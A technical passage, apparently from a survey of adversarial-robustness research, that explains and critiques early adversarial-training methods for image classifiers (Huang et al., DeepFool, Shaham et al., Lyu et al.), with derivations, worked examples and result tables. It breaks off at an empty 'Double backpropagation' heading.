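In their first version, Huang and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, so that a perturbation of zero would satisfy it, but their solutions belong to the correct one. Write $m_j$ for the lead and $d_j$ for the slope difference $T_j - T_J$. A perturbation of size $s$ can reduce the lead by at most $s\|d_j\|_*$, so the smallest sufficient size is $m_j / \|d_j\|_*$. Under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, the perturbations that achieve it are

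$$\delta_j = \frac{m_j\, d_j}{\|d_j\|_2^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_j = \frac{m_j \operatorname{sign}(d_j)}{\|d_j\|_1}.$$

The attack computes $\delta_j$ for every wrong class and keeps the smallest. No shorter perturbation can change the linearized network's label, because at least one wrong class's score would have to reach the correct class's score, and for class $j$ that takes a perturbation at least as large as $\delta_j$.

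In a two-pixel example, classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A is correct. The slopes of these probabilities with respect to the two pixels are $(-1, 1)$ for A, $(-1, 2)$ for B and $(2, -3)$ for C. They add up to zero for each pixel because the probabilities always add up to 1. B is 0.3 below A, and the difference in their slopes, $(0, 1)$, has length 1, so reaching B takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.3. C is 0.5 below A, but the difference in their slopes, $(3, -4)$, has length 5, so reaching C takes only 0.1. The attack therefore picks C, the least probable class, and returns $(0.06, -0.08)$, which brings both A and C to 0.46. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it also picks C and moves each pixel by $0.5/7$, or about 0.071.

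Linearizing probabilities works badly when the network is confident, because the softmax is nearly flat there. Suppose there are two classes and one pixel with a value of 5, and the correct class's score before the softmax exceeds the other's by exactly the pixel's value. The pixel has to fall by 5 to change the label. But the correct class has a probability of 0.993, and the formula estimates that the pixel has to fall by 74. The formula would give exactly 5 if it were applied to the scores. The experiments mostly avoid this problem because they use only the direction of the perturbation and set its length separately, although the error can still affect which class looks nearest.

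### DeepFool repeats the step

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), published in the same month, described an attack built on the same formula. This version works with any differentiable class outputs and repeats its step until the label changes, rather than stopping after one. Each step moves the image to the nearest boundary of the linearized classifier, and the attack then recomputes the slopes at the new point. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function.

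For example, suppose a classifier takes a one-pixel image $x$ and outputs +1 when $x^2 - 1$ is positive. DeepFool starts at $x = 2$, where the function has value 3 and slope 4, so the first step is $-0.75$. This gives 1.25, which is still on the same side of the boundary at 1. The next two steps give 1.025 and about 1.0003. DeepFool then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 so that the image crosses the boundary.

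DeepFool needed fewer than three steps on both average-sized and large networks. On LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, it took 110 milliseconds per MNIST image on a laptop, while the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds and produced slightly larger perturbations. On GoogLeNet, the average $\ell_2$ length of DeepFool's perturbations was about 0.2% of the length of the image.

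Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used the attack for training. They perturbed the images once, then trained an existing network on them for five more passes without updating the perturbations, so the method was not min-max. It still raised the average perturbation that DeepFool needed by about 50% on the MNIST networks, and it lowered LeNet's test error from 1% to 0.8%. Training on FGSM images raised LeNet's error to 4.4% and could make a network less robust than before.

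They suspected that the FGSM images were too far from the originals. A large enough change can make a handwritten 1 look almost like a 7, and training then teaches the network the wrong label. To check, they multiplied the DeepFool perturbations by 2 and 3, and this also reduced the robustness gained from training. The min-max objective carries the same risk because its adversary uses the full perturbation budget on every image, however close that image is to the boundary. Huang and colleagues leave the budget as a setting to tune.

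### Two ways to choose the training perturbation

The inner maximization requires the worst perturbation of a given size, whereas the attack finds the smallest one that changes the label. Huang and colleagues give two ways to convert one into the other.

The loss-based way uses the fact that cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. The worst perturbation is the one that lowers this probability most, which after linearization is

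$$\delta = -\varepsilon \frac{T_J}{\|T_J\|_2} \quad\text{for } \ell_2, \qquad \delta = -\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(T_J) \quad\text{for } \ell_\infty.$$

The printed formulas are missing their minus signs, so as written they would make the network more confident in the right answer. With the signs restored, the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is exactly FGSM, as the paper points out.

The class-based method targets misclassification directly. A small budget may not be enough to change the label, so the method takes the direction of the smallest label-changing perturbation and scales it to length $\varepsilon$. In the three-class example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, this gives $(0.06, -0.08)$, which makes C as probable as A. The loss-based perturbation of the same length is about $(0.071, -0.071)$. It lowers the probability of A slightly further, to 0.459, but raises that of C only to 0.454,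 so the network still classifies the input as A.

The class-based attack is slightly stronger than the loss-based one but takes more computation. When the two attacks perturbed images by an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5, a normally trained LeNet still classified 50.1% of them correctly under the class-based attack and 51.9% under the loss-based one. One pass of backpropagation computes the gradient of a single number, so the loss-based perturbation takes one pass. The class-based perturbation needs the gradients of all $K$ class probabilities and therefore takes $K$ passes, which means ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a thousand for a classifier with a thousand classes. Huang and colleagues trained only with the loss-based perturbation and used the class-based one as a test.

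The training loop is the same as Nøkland's, but with the $\ell_2$ perturbation in place of the FGSM step. A proposition in the paper justifies treating the perturbations as fixed during the update. The printed algorithm scales every perturbation to an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon$, whichever norm produced it. This is correct for the $\ell_2$ training in the experiments, but anyone who reused the algorithm with an $\ell_\infty$ budget on MNIST would move each pixel by only $\varepsilon/28$ instead of $\varepsilon$, because the $\ell_2$ length of a sign perturbation of 784 pixels is 28 times its change to each pixel.

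### Perturbing a hidden layer

Huang and colleagues also propose moving the adversary inside the network. They divide the layers into a lower part $N_{\text{rep}}$, which turns the image into a list of features, and an upper part $N_{\text{cal}}$, which classifies those features. The adversary perturbs the features instead of the pixels:

$$\min_{N_{\text{rep}},\, N_{\text{cal}}} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(N_{\text{cal}}(N_{\text{rep}}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

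The algorithm runs the image through the lower part, finds the worst perturbation of the result by backpropagating through the upper part, and then updates both parts. Finding the perturbation takes less computation than before because the backward pass stops at the hidden layer.

But the adversary's budget means much less at a hidden layer than at the input. Pixels have a fixed range, while the features have whatever scale the lower layers give them. If those layers multiply their output by ten and the upper layers divide it by ten, the network computes the same function of the image, but the budget is effectively one tenth as large. Training can therefore lower the hidden-layer loss without making the network more robust to changed images. The perturbed features also may not correspond to any possible image.

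This variant performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the loss-based attack on the pixels was 60.4%, compared with 76.0% for training on perturbed images. Its accuracy was this low even with batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside a network and was added to stabilize the training.

In the first version of the paper, a small network with two hidden layers scored 80.2% on MNIST with the variant and 86.0% with perturbed images. A later revision lowered the variant's figure to 67.3%. The authors also concede that there is no principled way to choose where to divide the network.

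### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

"Learning with a Strong Adversary" tested each trained network on attacks computed against that network's own weights. On MNIST, the perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5, which could change every pixel by about 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 or turn two black pixels completely white. On CIFAR-10, the length was 0.5, and the network had six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks without batch normalization.

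| Training method | LeNet, MNIST: clean | Loss-based attack | Sign attack | CIFAR-10: clean | Loss-based attack | Sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.1 | 51.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| Dropout | 99.2 | 53.2 | 76.9 | 88.1 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.6 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 99.3 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 80.3 |

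Both forms of adversarial training made a very large difference. On LeNet, the error rate under the loss-based attack was 9.3% with the older method and 3.7% with the new one. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was only 1.5 percentage points. The tables give one figure per method and don't show how much results varied between training runs, so a difference this small could be partly due to chance.

Huang and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they reported a small drop in clean accuracy, from 88.1% with dropout alone to 86.4% with dropout and the adversary.

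The comparison on the two-layer MNIST network changed most between versions. In November, Huang and colleagues reported 71.3% for the method of Goodfellow and colleagues under the loss-based attack and 86.0% for their own. A later revision gave 72.4% and 86.1%, and the final version gives 84.4% and 86.7%. Most of the change came from the older method, whose result rose 12 points between the last two sets of figures. The newer method's lead fell from nearly 15 points in November to about 2 in the final version.

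The most likely explanation is that the later revision used better settings for the older method. The first version gave every network 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The revision used 100 units per layer for normal training, 200 for dropout and 500 for the two adversarial methods, so differences between the adversarial methods and the other two may partly reflect network size. Anyone who cites the early figures overstates how much the min-max method added.

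The results also support the complaint about testing on images made against another network. Each experiment included one set of images shared by all the methods, supposedly made by attacking the normally trained network. On CIFAR-10, the dropout network got 77.4% of these right but only 48.0% when the attack used its own weights, so testing only on the shared images would have made dropout look like a good defence.

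The normally trained network should have the same accuracy on this shared set as under a direct loss-based attack, because the images should be the same. On CIFAR-10, however, its accuracy is 76.9% on the shared set and 42.0% under the direct attack, and the MNIST tables contain similar gaps. Either the shared images came from another network, perhaps a second one trained in the same way, or the description of the test is wrong.

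### Sign perturbations under an $\ell_2$ budget

The abstract describes the new attack as more efficient than existing ones, meaning that it reduces accuracy more for a given size of perturbation. This result depends largely on the choice of norm. Huang and colleagues measure size in the $\ell_2$ norm, even for the sign attack, which is the best linear step only under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to a two-pixel input is $(3, -4)$. To first order, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if it follows the gradient and by 0.495 if it follows the gradient's signs. If each pixel may instead change by up to 0.1, the sign perturbation raises the loss by 0.7. A perturbation along the gradient, scaled until its larger entry reaches the limit, is $(0.075, -0.1)$ and raises the loss by only 0.625.

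The difference grows when the slopes are uneven. For $n$ pixels with non-zero slopes, a sign perturbation achieves this fraction of the best linear gain at the same $\ell_2$ length:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2}.$$

It equals 1 only if all the slopes have the same size. If a quarter of the pixels have equal slopes and the rest have slopes near zero, it is about one half, because most of the sign attack's length comes from changing pixels that hardly affect the loss. We should expect uneven slopes on MNIST, where much of each image is empty background.

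The loss-based attack and FGSM maximize the same linear approximation of the loss, and each is optimal under its own norm, so the loss-based attack is not a better search method than FGSM. The class-based attack targets a particular wrong class, but Huang and colleagues found it only slightly better than the loss-based one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with DeepFool in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, using two networks on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. In the $\ell_2$ norm, FGSM perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using the $\ell_\infty$ version of DeepFool, the ratios fell to between 1.9 and 3.0. For LeNet on MNIST, the ratio fell from 5 to 2.6.

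FGSM therefore still does worse than DeepFool even in its own norm, but partly because of how the comparison was set up. FGSM had a single step size for a whole data set, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, while DeepFool found a separate length for each image. A step long enough to fool the harder images is longer than most images need.

The norm also affects the comparison between training methods. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their networks on $\ell_2$ perturbations, while the method of Goodfellow and colleagues trains on sign perturbations. This mismatch doesn't explain the whole difference, because the table shows that the older method does not win even under the sign attack. However, its disadvantage on LeNet falls from nearly 6 points to 1. Since both methods are close to 100% accuracy in that test, the ratio of their errors is a fairer measure, and it also falls,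 from 2.5 to 1.7.

Even the sign attack in these tests differed from the one the older method was built to resist. At an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5, it changes each MNIST pixel by at most about 0.054 if nearly all the slopes are non-zero, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained and tested with changes of 0.25. A comparison at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of that size might have given a different result.

The experiments of Huang and colleagues don't show how much the min-max objective itself contributed, because the two methods differ in the norm of the perturbation and in whether half of the loss comes from clean images. They could have separated these effects by training a network on half-clean batches with $\ell_2$ perturbations, or on sign perturbations alone, as Nøkland had done a month earlier, but they tested neither.

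## What did the local-stability paper propose and find?

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban started from robust optimization and worked out how to apply it to a neural network, whereas Huang and colleagues had built a training method around an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training informally as a min-max problem over $\ell_\infty$ balls, and Shaham and colleagues wanted to make that description rigorous. Their term "local stability" means that a network's output should hardly change when its input moves slightly away from a training point.

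### From uncertain data to perturbed images

The paper's introductory example is a linear program, which minimizes a cost subject to linear constraints. If the coefficients are uncertain, a robust solution must satisfy the constraints for every value they could take. Suppose a smelter has to deliver 1 tonne of metal, and a tonne of ore usually yields 0.5 tonnes but may yield as little as 0.4. The ordinary solution, buying 2 tonnes of ore, gives only 0.8 tonnes of metal in the worst case, so the robust solution is to buy 2.5 tonnes.

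For a network, the uncertain data are the training images and the solution is the set of weights. There are no constraints to violate, so only the worst-case loss remains. This gives the min-max objective, with the norm ball around $x_i$ replaced by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ that can be any neighbourhood of $x_i$. Each image has its own set, so the adversary can choose each perturbation independently. The inner problem therefore splits into $m$ separate searches, and a program can attack one small batch at a time. If the adversary had a total perturbation budget for the whole training set, as in the support vector machine result of Xu and colleagues, it would first have to decide how to divide that budget among the images.

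Shaham and colleagues expected the network to resist adversarial examples, since these usually lie close to training or test points. They also expected it to do better on clean test images, provided that many of them lie close to training images of the same class. If a test image lies inside $\mathcal{U}_i$ and has the label $y_i$, its loss cannot exceed the inner maximum for example $i$. But the paper does not measure how many test images lie inside any of these sets.

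It also argues from linear models, where robustness and regularization sometimes coincide. Besides the lasso and the support vector machine, it cites a version of ridge regression. The adversary there may add any matrix $\Delta$ to the data matrix $X$, as long as the squares of all the entries of $\Delta$ sum to at most $\gamma^2$:

$$\min_\beta \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \gamma} \|t - (X+\Delta)\beta\|_2 = \min_\beta \big\{ \|t - X\beta\|_2 + \gamma\|\beta\|_2 \big\}.$$

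Here all the features share one budget, whereas in the lasso result each feature has its own. The adversary does the most damage by changing each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so the penalty becomes the $\ell_2$ norm of the coefficients instead of a weighted $\ell_1$ norm.

These equalities make it plausible that adversarial training has a regularizing effect on networks, but they do not prove it. The paper compares its contribution to the work of Wager, Wang and Liang, who connected dropout to a weighted form of ridge regression after practitioners had found that dropout worked. But it derives no comparable penalty for adversarially trained networks, so it falls short of its stated goal of "a full theoretical understanding of adversarial training."

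### One step up, one step down

Shaham and colleagues call the exact inner maximization intractable in general, and they consider it impractical to solve either the inner or the outer problem fully at every iteration. Their Algorithm 1 takes one step on each instead. For every batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the input gradient of each image's loss with the current weights.
2. It moves each image to the point of $\mathcal{U}_i$ where the linearized loss is highest.
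3. It updates the weights with one descent step on the loss at the moved images.

Training never updates the weights on the original images. With an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the method is Nøkland's, and with an $\ell_2$ ball, it is the training loop of Huang and colleagues.

Each batch takes two forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so the authors expect training to take twice as long. On CIFAR-10 the networks needed about as many epochs as in ordinary training, so the total time should also roughly double. Nøkland had measured an increase of about 70%.

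The paper describes the algorithm as minimizing a surrogate for the true objective, the first-order expansion of the loss. In fact, the algorithm uses the expansion only to choose the perturbation, then computes the real loss at the perturbed image. The two losses can differ greatly. In the earlier regression with one example and a budget of 1, a weight of 0.9 gives a linearized worst case of 0.19, but Algorithm 1 trains on the real squared error of 1.

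For general uncertainty sets, the paper suggests solvers such as L-BFGS or projected gradient descent (PGD). This suggestion directly follows a remark about the linearized problem, so it is probably not an early proposal of the training method that Mądry and colleagues later based on PGD. In the linearized problem the slopes never change, and PGD in a norm ball ends at the same point as a single step. Ten PGD steps on the real loss would require eleven passes per weight update instead of two, and the paper reports no experiment of this kind.

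### Earlier methods as choices of uncertainty set

A general $\mathcal{U}_i$ lets the framework cover several existing methods. Using an $\ell_\infty$ ball as $\mathcal{U}_i$ gives the FGSM perturbation, from which Shaham and colleagues conclude that the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues is a special case of Algorithm 1. This claim is inaccurate as stated, because half of that loss comes from clean images, and Algorithm 1 never trains on them.

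The claim becomes true if every image appears in the training set twice, once with an uncertainty set that contains only the image itself and once with an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The two copies contribute the clean loss and the perturbed loss with equal weight, and their sum is twice the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The paper does not make this argument, but its objective permits this construction because each training example may have a different uncertainty set.

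The paper's other example is the manifold tangent classifier, which Salah Rifai and colleagues published in 2011. It assumes that natural data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A handwritten 3 can lean, shift or thicken and remain a 3, but changing its pixels independently soon makes it stop looking like handwriting. If different classes lie near different surfaces with little data between them, a classifier's output should stay constant as an image moves along its class's surface.

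Rifai and colleagues estimate the directions of the surface at each training point with a contractive autoencoder, a network that learns a compact code for the data. A penalty on the code's sensitivity to the input makes it respond only to movements along the surface. They then train the classifier with the loss

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \sum_k \langle u_k, h \rangle^2,$$

where $h$ is the input gradient of the classifier's output, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the vectors $u_k$ form a basis of the tangent plane, which is the plane that touches the surface at $x$.

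To get a similar penalty from robust optimization, let the uncertainty set be the part of the surface within an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ of $x$. For a small $r$ this is nearly flat, so the adversary can choose any perturbation $\delta$ in the tangent plane with length at most $r$. Let $g$ be the input gradient of the loss and $\Pi g$ its projection onto the plane. The part of $g$ at right angles to the plane contributes nothing to the inner product with $\delta$, so $\langle g, \delta \rangle = \langle \Pi g, \delta \rangle$. The best step therefore follows $\Pi g$, and the linearized worst-case loss is

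$$L(\theta, x, y) + r\|\Pi g\|_2 = L(\theta, x, y) + r \sqrt{\sum_k \langle u_k, g \rangle^2}$$

if the basis vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

The two penalties are similar but not equal. Rifai and colleagues penalize the squared slopes of the output, whereas the robust version penalizes the length of the loss gradient, and only the loss gradient depends on the label. Shaham and colleagues describe the two only as analogous.

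Restricting the adversary to the surface can weaken it greatly. For the two-pixel input gradient $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1, an unrestricted $\ell_2$ adversary raises the linearized loss by 0.5. If the surface runs along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the best allowed step is $(-0.06, -0.08)$, which raises it by only 0.14. The paper also mentions the claim that adversarial examples lie in "blind spots" where natural data do not occur. If so, this uncertainty set leaves out the inputs an attacker would use, and training on it protects mainly against natural variation. The experiments used only norm balls.

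### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, the authors trained an ordinary network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They attacked it with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ steps and collected 1,203 adversarial examples, all made from test images that the network classified correctly. They then retrained the network with Algorithm 1, using one of the three norms each time. For CIFAR-10, they used a version of VGG, a deep convolutional network, and collected 1,547 adversarial examples with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ steps. The table gives accuracies in percent from the last version of the preprint, dated January 2016.

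| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: stored adversarial | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: stored adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09 | 0 | 90.79 | 0 |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_1$ | 99.16 | 33.83 | – | – |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_2$ | 99.28 | 76.55 | 91.04 | 59.72 |
| Algorithm 1, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.33 | 79.96 | 90.95 | 64.06 |

The zeros in the first row appear because the authors kept only images that fooled the ordinary network. A second ordinary network with different starting weights would probably have classified some of these images correctly. Without such a control, the table does not show how much of the improvement on stored images comes from adversarial training. The authors also don't report how many images they attacked to collect these examples, so we can't tell how often the attacks succeeded.

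A stronger test used FGSM with a range of step sizes to make new adversarial examples from each network's own weights. All the retrained networks resisted these examples better than the ordinary ones on both data sets. On MNIST this included the networks trained on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ steps, although FGSM takes an $\ell_\infty$ step. On CIFAR-10 the $\ell_\infty$ network did clearly better than the $\ell_2$ one, as expected, since it had trained on the same kind of step that the attack uses. By contrast, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, whom the paper cites, found in an experiment on music that training on adversarial examples did not improve resistance to them.

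The improvements on clean images are small. On MNIST, the $\ell_\infty$ network made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images, compared with 91 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ network made 896 mistakes and the ordinary one 921. If we treat each pair of test results as independent samples, the MNIST gain is nearly two standard errors and the CIFAR-10 gain is well under one. All five retrained networks beat the ordinary network for their data set, which is some evidence of a real effect. But each data set had only one ordinary network, and if its training run was unlucky, every retrained network would look better by comparison.

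The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Sergey Zagoruyko published the original network in a July 2015 blog post, with its accuracy of 92.45% in the title. Shaham and colleagues turned off the random flipping of half the images in each batch, and their baseline reached 90.79%. If the missing flips account for most of this difference, then flipping, a standard way to vary training images, raised clean accuracy several times as much as adversarial training, which added at most 0.25 points.

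### Changing a single pixel

The $\ell_1$ attack puts its whole perturbation budget on the pixel where the loss has the steepest slope. The paper shows several MNIST digits that the ordinary network classified correctly until the attack changed one pixel. Finding that pixel took one gradient computation rather than a search through all 784. The paper presents this as a by-product and doesn't report how often the one-pixel attack works.

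Training on images from the $\ell_1$ adversary, which changes one pixel, helped much less than training on the other two kinds, probably because changing one pixel usually makes an image only slightly harder to classify. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a single pixel can change by at most 1, so the linear gain cannot exceed the largest slope. An $\ell_\infty$ step of 0.1 gains 0.1 times the sum of all 784 slopes, or 78.4 times their average size. The one-pixel change is therefore stronger only if one slope is more than 78.4 times the average.

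### The missing radius

Shaham and colleagues do not state the radius of the uncertainty sets used for training or the step sizes used to make the stored adversarial examples. They refer readers to a public code repository, RobustTraining, for the experimental scripts.

Without the radii, the table does not show which norm is best to train with. An $\ell_\infty$ step of 0.1 on an MNIST image has an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8 if every slope is non-zero. $\ell_2$ steps of length 1 would be about a third as long, which could explain the lower score of a network trained on them. The paper also reports only one accuracy for the whole collection of stored examples, so if most of them came from $\ell_\infty$ steps, the $\ell_\infty$ network had an advantage.

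The radius also determines whether the training problem has a good solution. If the uncertainty sets of two images with different labels overlap, no classifier can be right everywhere in both. The paper cites a related result by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, who showed that no classifier can be robust unless the classes are sufficiently distinguishable. For a linear classifier, one measure of distinguishability is the distance between the average inputs of the classes. A reader who knew the training radius could compare it with the distances between images of different classes. For CIFAR-10, the reader would also need the preprocessing details, because a step of 0.1 on rescaled images may not be a change of 0.1 in brightness.

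### Publication

Unlike *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Shaham and colleagues' paper was published in a journal. It appeared in volume 307 of *Neurocomputing* in 2018, after the paper by Mądry and colleagues. The title of the journal version replaces "neural nets" with "supervised models". The broader term fits the method because Algorithm 1 requires only labelled data and a loss with gradients with respect to the weights and the input. Logistic regression, for example, meets these requirements.

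## How does a worst-case loss become a penalty on the gradient?

Huang et al. and Shaham et al. looked for a perturbation that raises the loss and then trained on it. Lyu et al., in work presented at the data-mining conference ICDM 2015, took the perturbation that most increases a linear approximation of the loss and substituted it back into the objective. This removes the search for a perturbation and leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of its input gradient.

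### The inner maximum for any norm

Lyu and colleagues limit the perturbation in a general $p$-norm, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm, and as $p$ grows the norm approaches the $\ell_\infty$ norm. After linearization, the adversary maximizes $\langle g, \delta \rangle$ subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $g = \nabla_x L$ is the input gradient.

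The best perturbation uses the whole budget, because lengthening any perturbation that raises the linearized loss raises it further. At the best point on the edge of the ball, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple $\lambda$ of the gradient of the norm (the method of Lagrange multipliers). For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, this means that each $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and that

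$$|g_i| = \lambda \left( \frac{|\delta_i|}{\varepsilon} \right)^{p-1}.$$

Let $p^* = p/(p-1)$, so that $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. Raising both sides to the power $p^*$ turns the right-hand side into $\lambda^{p^*} |\delta_i|^p / \varepsilon^p$. Summed over all coordinates, this is just $\lambda^{p^*}$, because $\|\delta\|_p = \varepsilon$. So $\lambda = \|g\|_{p^*}$, and solving for the perturbation gives

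$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}} \right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

The $p^*$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm, so this perturbation raises the linearized loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$. The min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimization:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_{p^*}.$$

For example, if $p = 3$, the input gradient is $(3, -4)$ and the budget is 0.1, then $p^*$ is 1.5 and the dual norm of the gradient is about 5.58. The best step is about $(0.073, -0.085)$, which gains 0.558. This is between the gains of the $\ell_2$ adversary (0.5) and the $\ell_\infty$ adversary (0.7).

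The three familiar cases follow from the exponent $1/(p-1)$. At $p = \infty$ it is 0, so the step depends only on the signs of the slopes, as in FGSM, and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, so the step changes only the pixel with the steepest slope, and the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the size of that slope. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, so the step follows the gradient and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

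Lyu and colleagues preferred $p = 2$, which they call standard gradient regularization. They found the $p = 1$ penalty unappealing because it acts on only one slope at a time, and the $p = \infty$ penalty unnatural because it doesn't treat all directions alike. For instance, the gradients $(3, -4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same length, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 7 and 5. These concerns are reasonable if the aim is better accuracy on clean images. For defence, the relevant penalty depends on the attacker's budget, and it is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ if the attacker can change every pixel by $\varepsilon$.

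### Curvature and Gaussian noise

For $p = 2$, the paper also works out the next term of the expansion, $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Lyu and colleagues replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This approximation keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear functions of the input. If the outputs are the class probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly $g g^\top$, and the expansion becomes

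$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L + \varepsilon\|g\|_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|g\|_2^2.$$

The squared length $\|g\|_2^2$ is the trace of $gg^\top$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Lyu and colleagues use the approximation in reverse to replace this trace with the trace of $H$. Christopher Bishop had shown in the 1990s that training on inputs with added Gaussian noise amounts to penalizing the same trace. The last term therefore resembles the effect of noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ per pixel. On MNIST, such noise typically has length $28\varepsilon$, while the adversary's perturbation has length only $\varepsilon$.

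The resemblance is loose, as logistic regression shows. Let $q$ be the probability of the correct label and $w$ the weights. The true matrix $H$ is $q(1-q)\,ww^\top$, while $gg^\top$ is $(1-q)^2\,ww^\top$. The two are equal at $q = 0.5$, but at $q = 0.9$ the true curvature is nine times as large, so the penalty understates the effect of noise on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Applying the Gauss–Newton approximation to the score before it is converted to a probability gives the exact matrix in this case.

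### Training on the perturbed image instead

Lyu and colleagues computed $\delta$ for each image, added it, and made an ordinary weight update on the perturbed image with $\delta$ held fixed. They did not compute the norm of the input gradient and lower it directly, as the penalized objective suggests. Their procedure is the same as the training loop of Huang and colleagues when $p = 2$ and Nøkland's when $p = \infty$.

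The weight gradient on the perturbed image expands to

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i} + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

Adding the sum to the clean gradient gives the gradient of the penalized loss. The best $\delta$ also changes with the weights, but this doesn't affect the penalty's gradient because $\delta$ already maximizes the linearized loss. The two methods differ by the remaining terms.

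Take logistic regression on one pixel with the value 1, the label +1 and a weight of 2. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is nearly the same on the perturbed image (−0.1277) as for the penalized loss (−0.1283). With a budget of 0.5, the two derivatives differ more, at −0.134 and −0.165.

With an even larger budget, the penalized loss can be lower for the worse classifier. With a budget of 1.5, the adversary can move the pixel to −0.5, on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

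| Weight | True worst-case loss | Penalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 0.0007 |

Increasing the weight from 2 to 10 nearly quadruples the true worst-case loss but shrinks the penalized loss almost to zero. The penalty depends only on the slope at the original image, where the logistic loss is nearly flat once the model is confident. Training on the perturbed image, at −0.5, would avoid this underestimate because the loss there is the 5.01 in the table.

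### Results on clean images

To choose the budget, Lyu and colleagues tried $\ell_2$ lengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on MNIST with a small network of sigmoid units. They chose 1 and used it for the larger MNIST networks without further tuning. For CIFAR-10 they raised it to 2, because a colour image has about four times as many coordinates and the $\ell_2$ length grows with the square root of that number. The table gives test errors in percent for maxout networks, all with dropout.

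| Network | Without adversary | $p = \infty$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Convolutional maxout, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Small convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 12.93 | – | 12.28 |

The sigmoid network reached an error of 0.93%, slightly better than maxout with dropout alone. On CIFAR-10, the method also lowered the error from 14.05% to 13.26% when the networks trained on only 40,000 of the 50,000 images.

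All three results improve, but only slightly, with 16, 6 and 65 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. If we treat each pair of results as independent samples, none of the differences reaches 1.5 standard errors. The baselines are mostly figures from earlier publications, and a later table in the paper lists the CIFAR-10 baseline error as 13.08% instead of 12.93%.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that $p = 2$ consistently outperforms FGSM training, but the evidence is weak. On the convolutional network, the difference is two images. On the ordinary maxout network, the 0.84% is an early result from Goodfellow and colleagues. Their larger network had since matched the 0.78%, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The paper's only robustness tests used Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether the penalty protects against an adversary.

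### Double backpropagation

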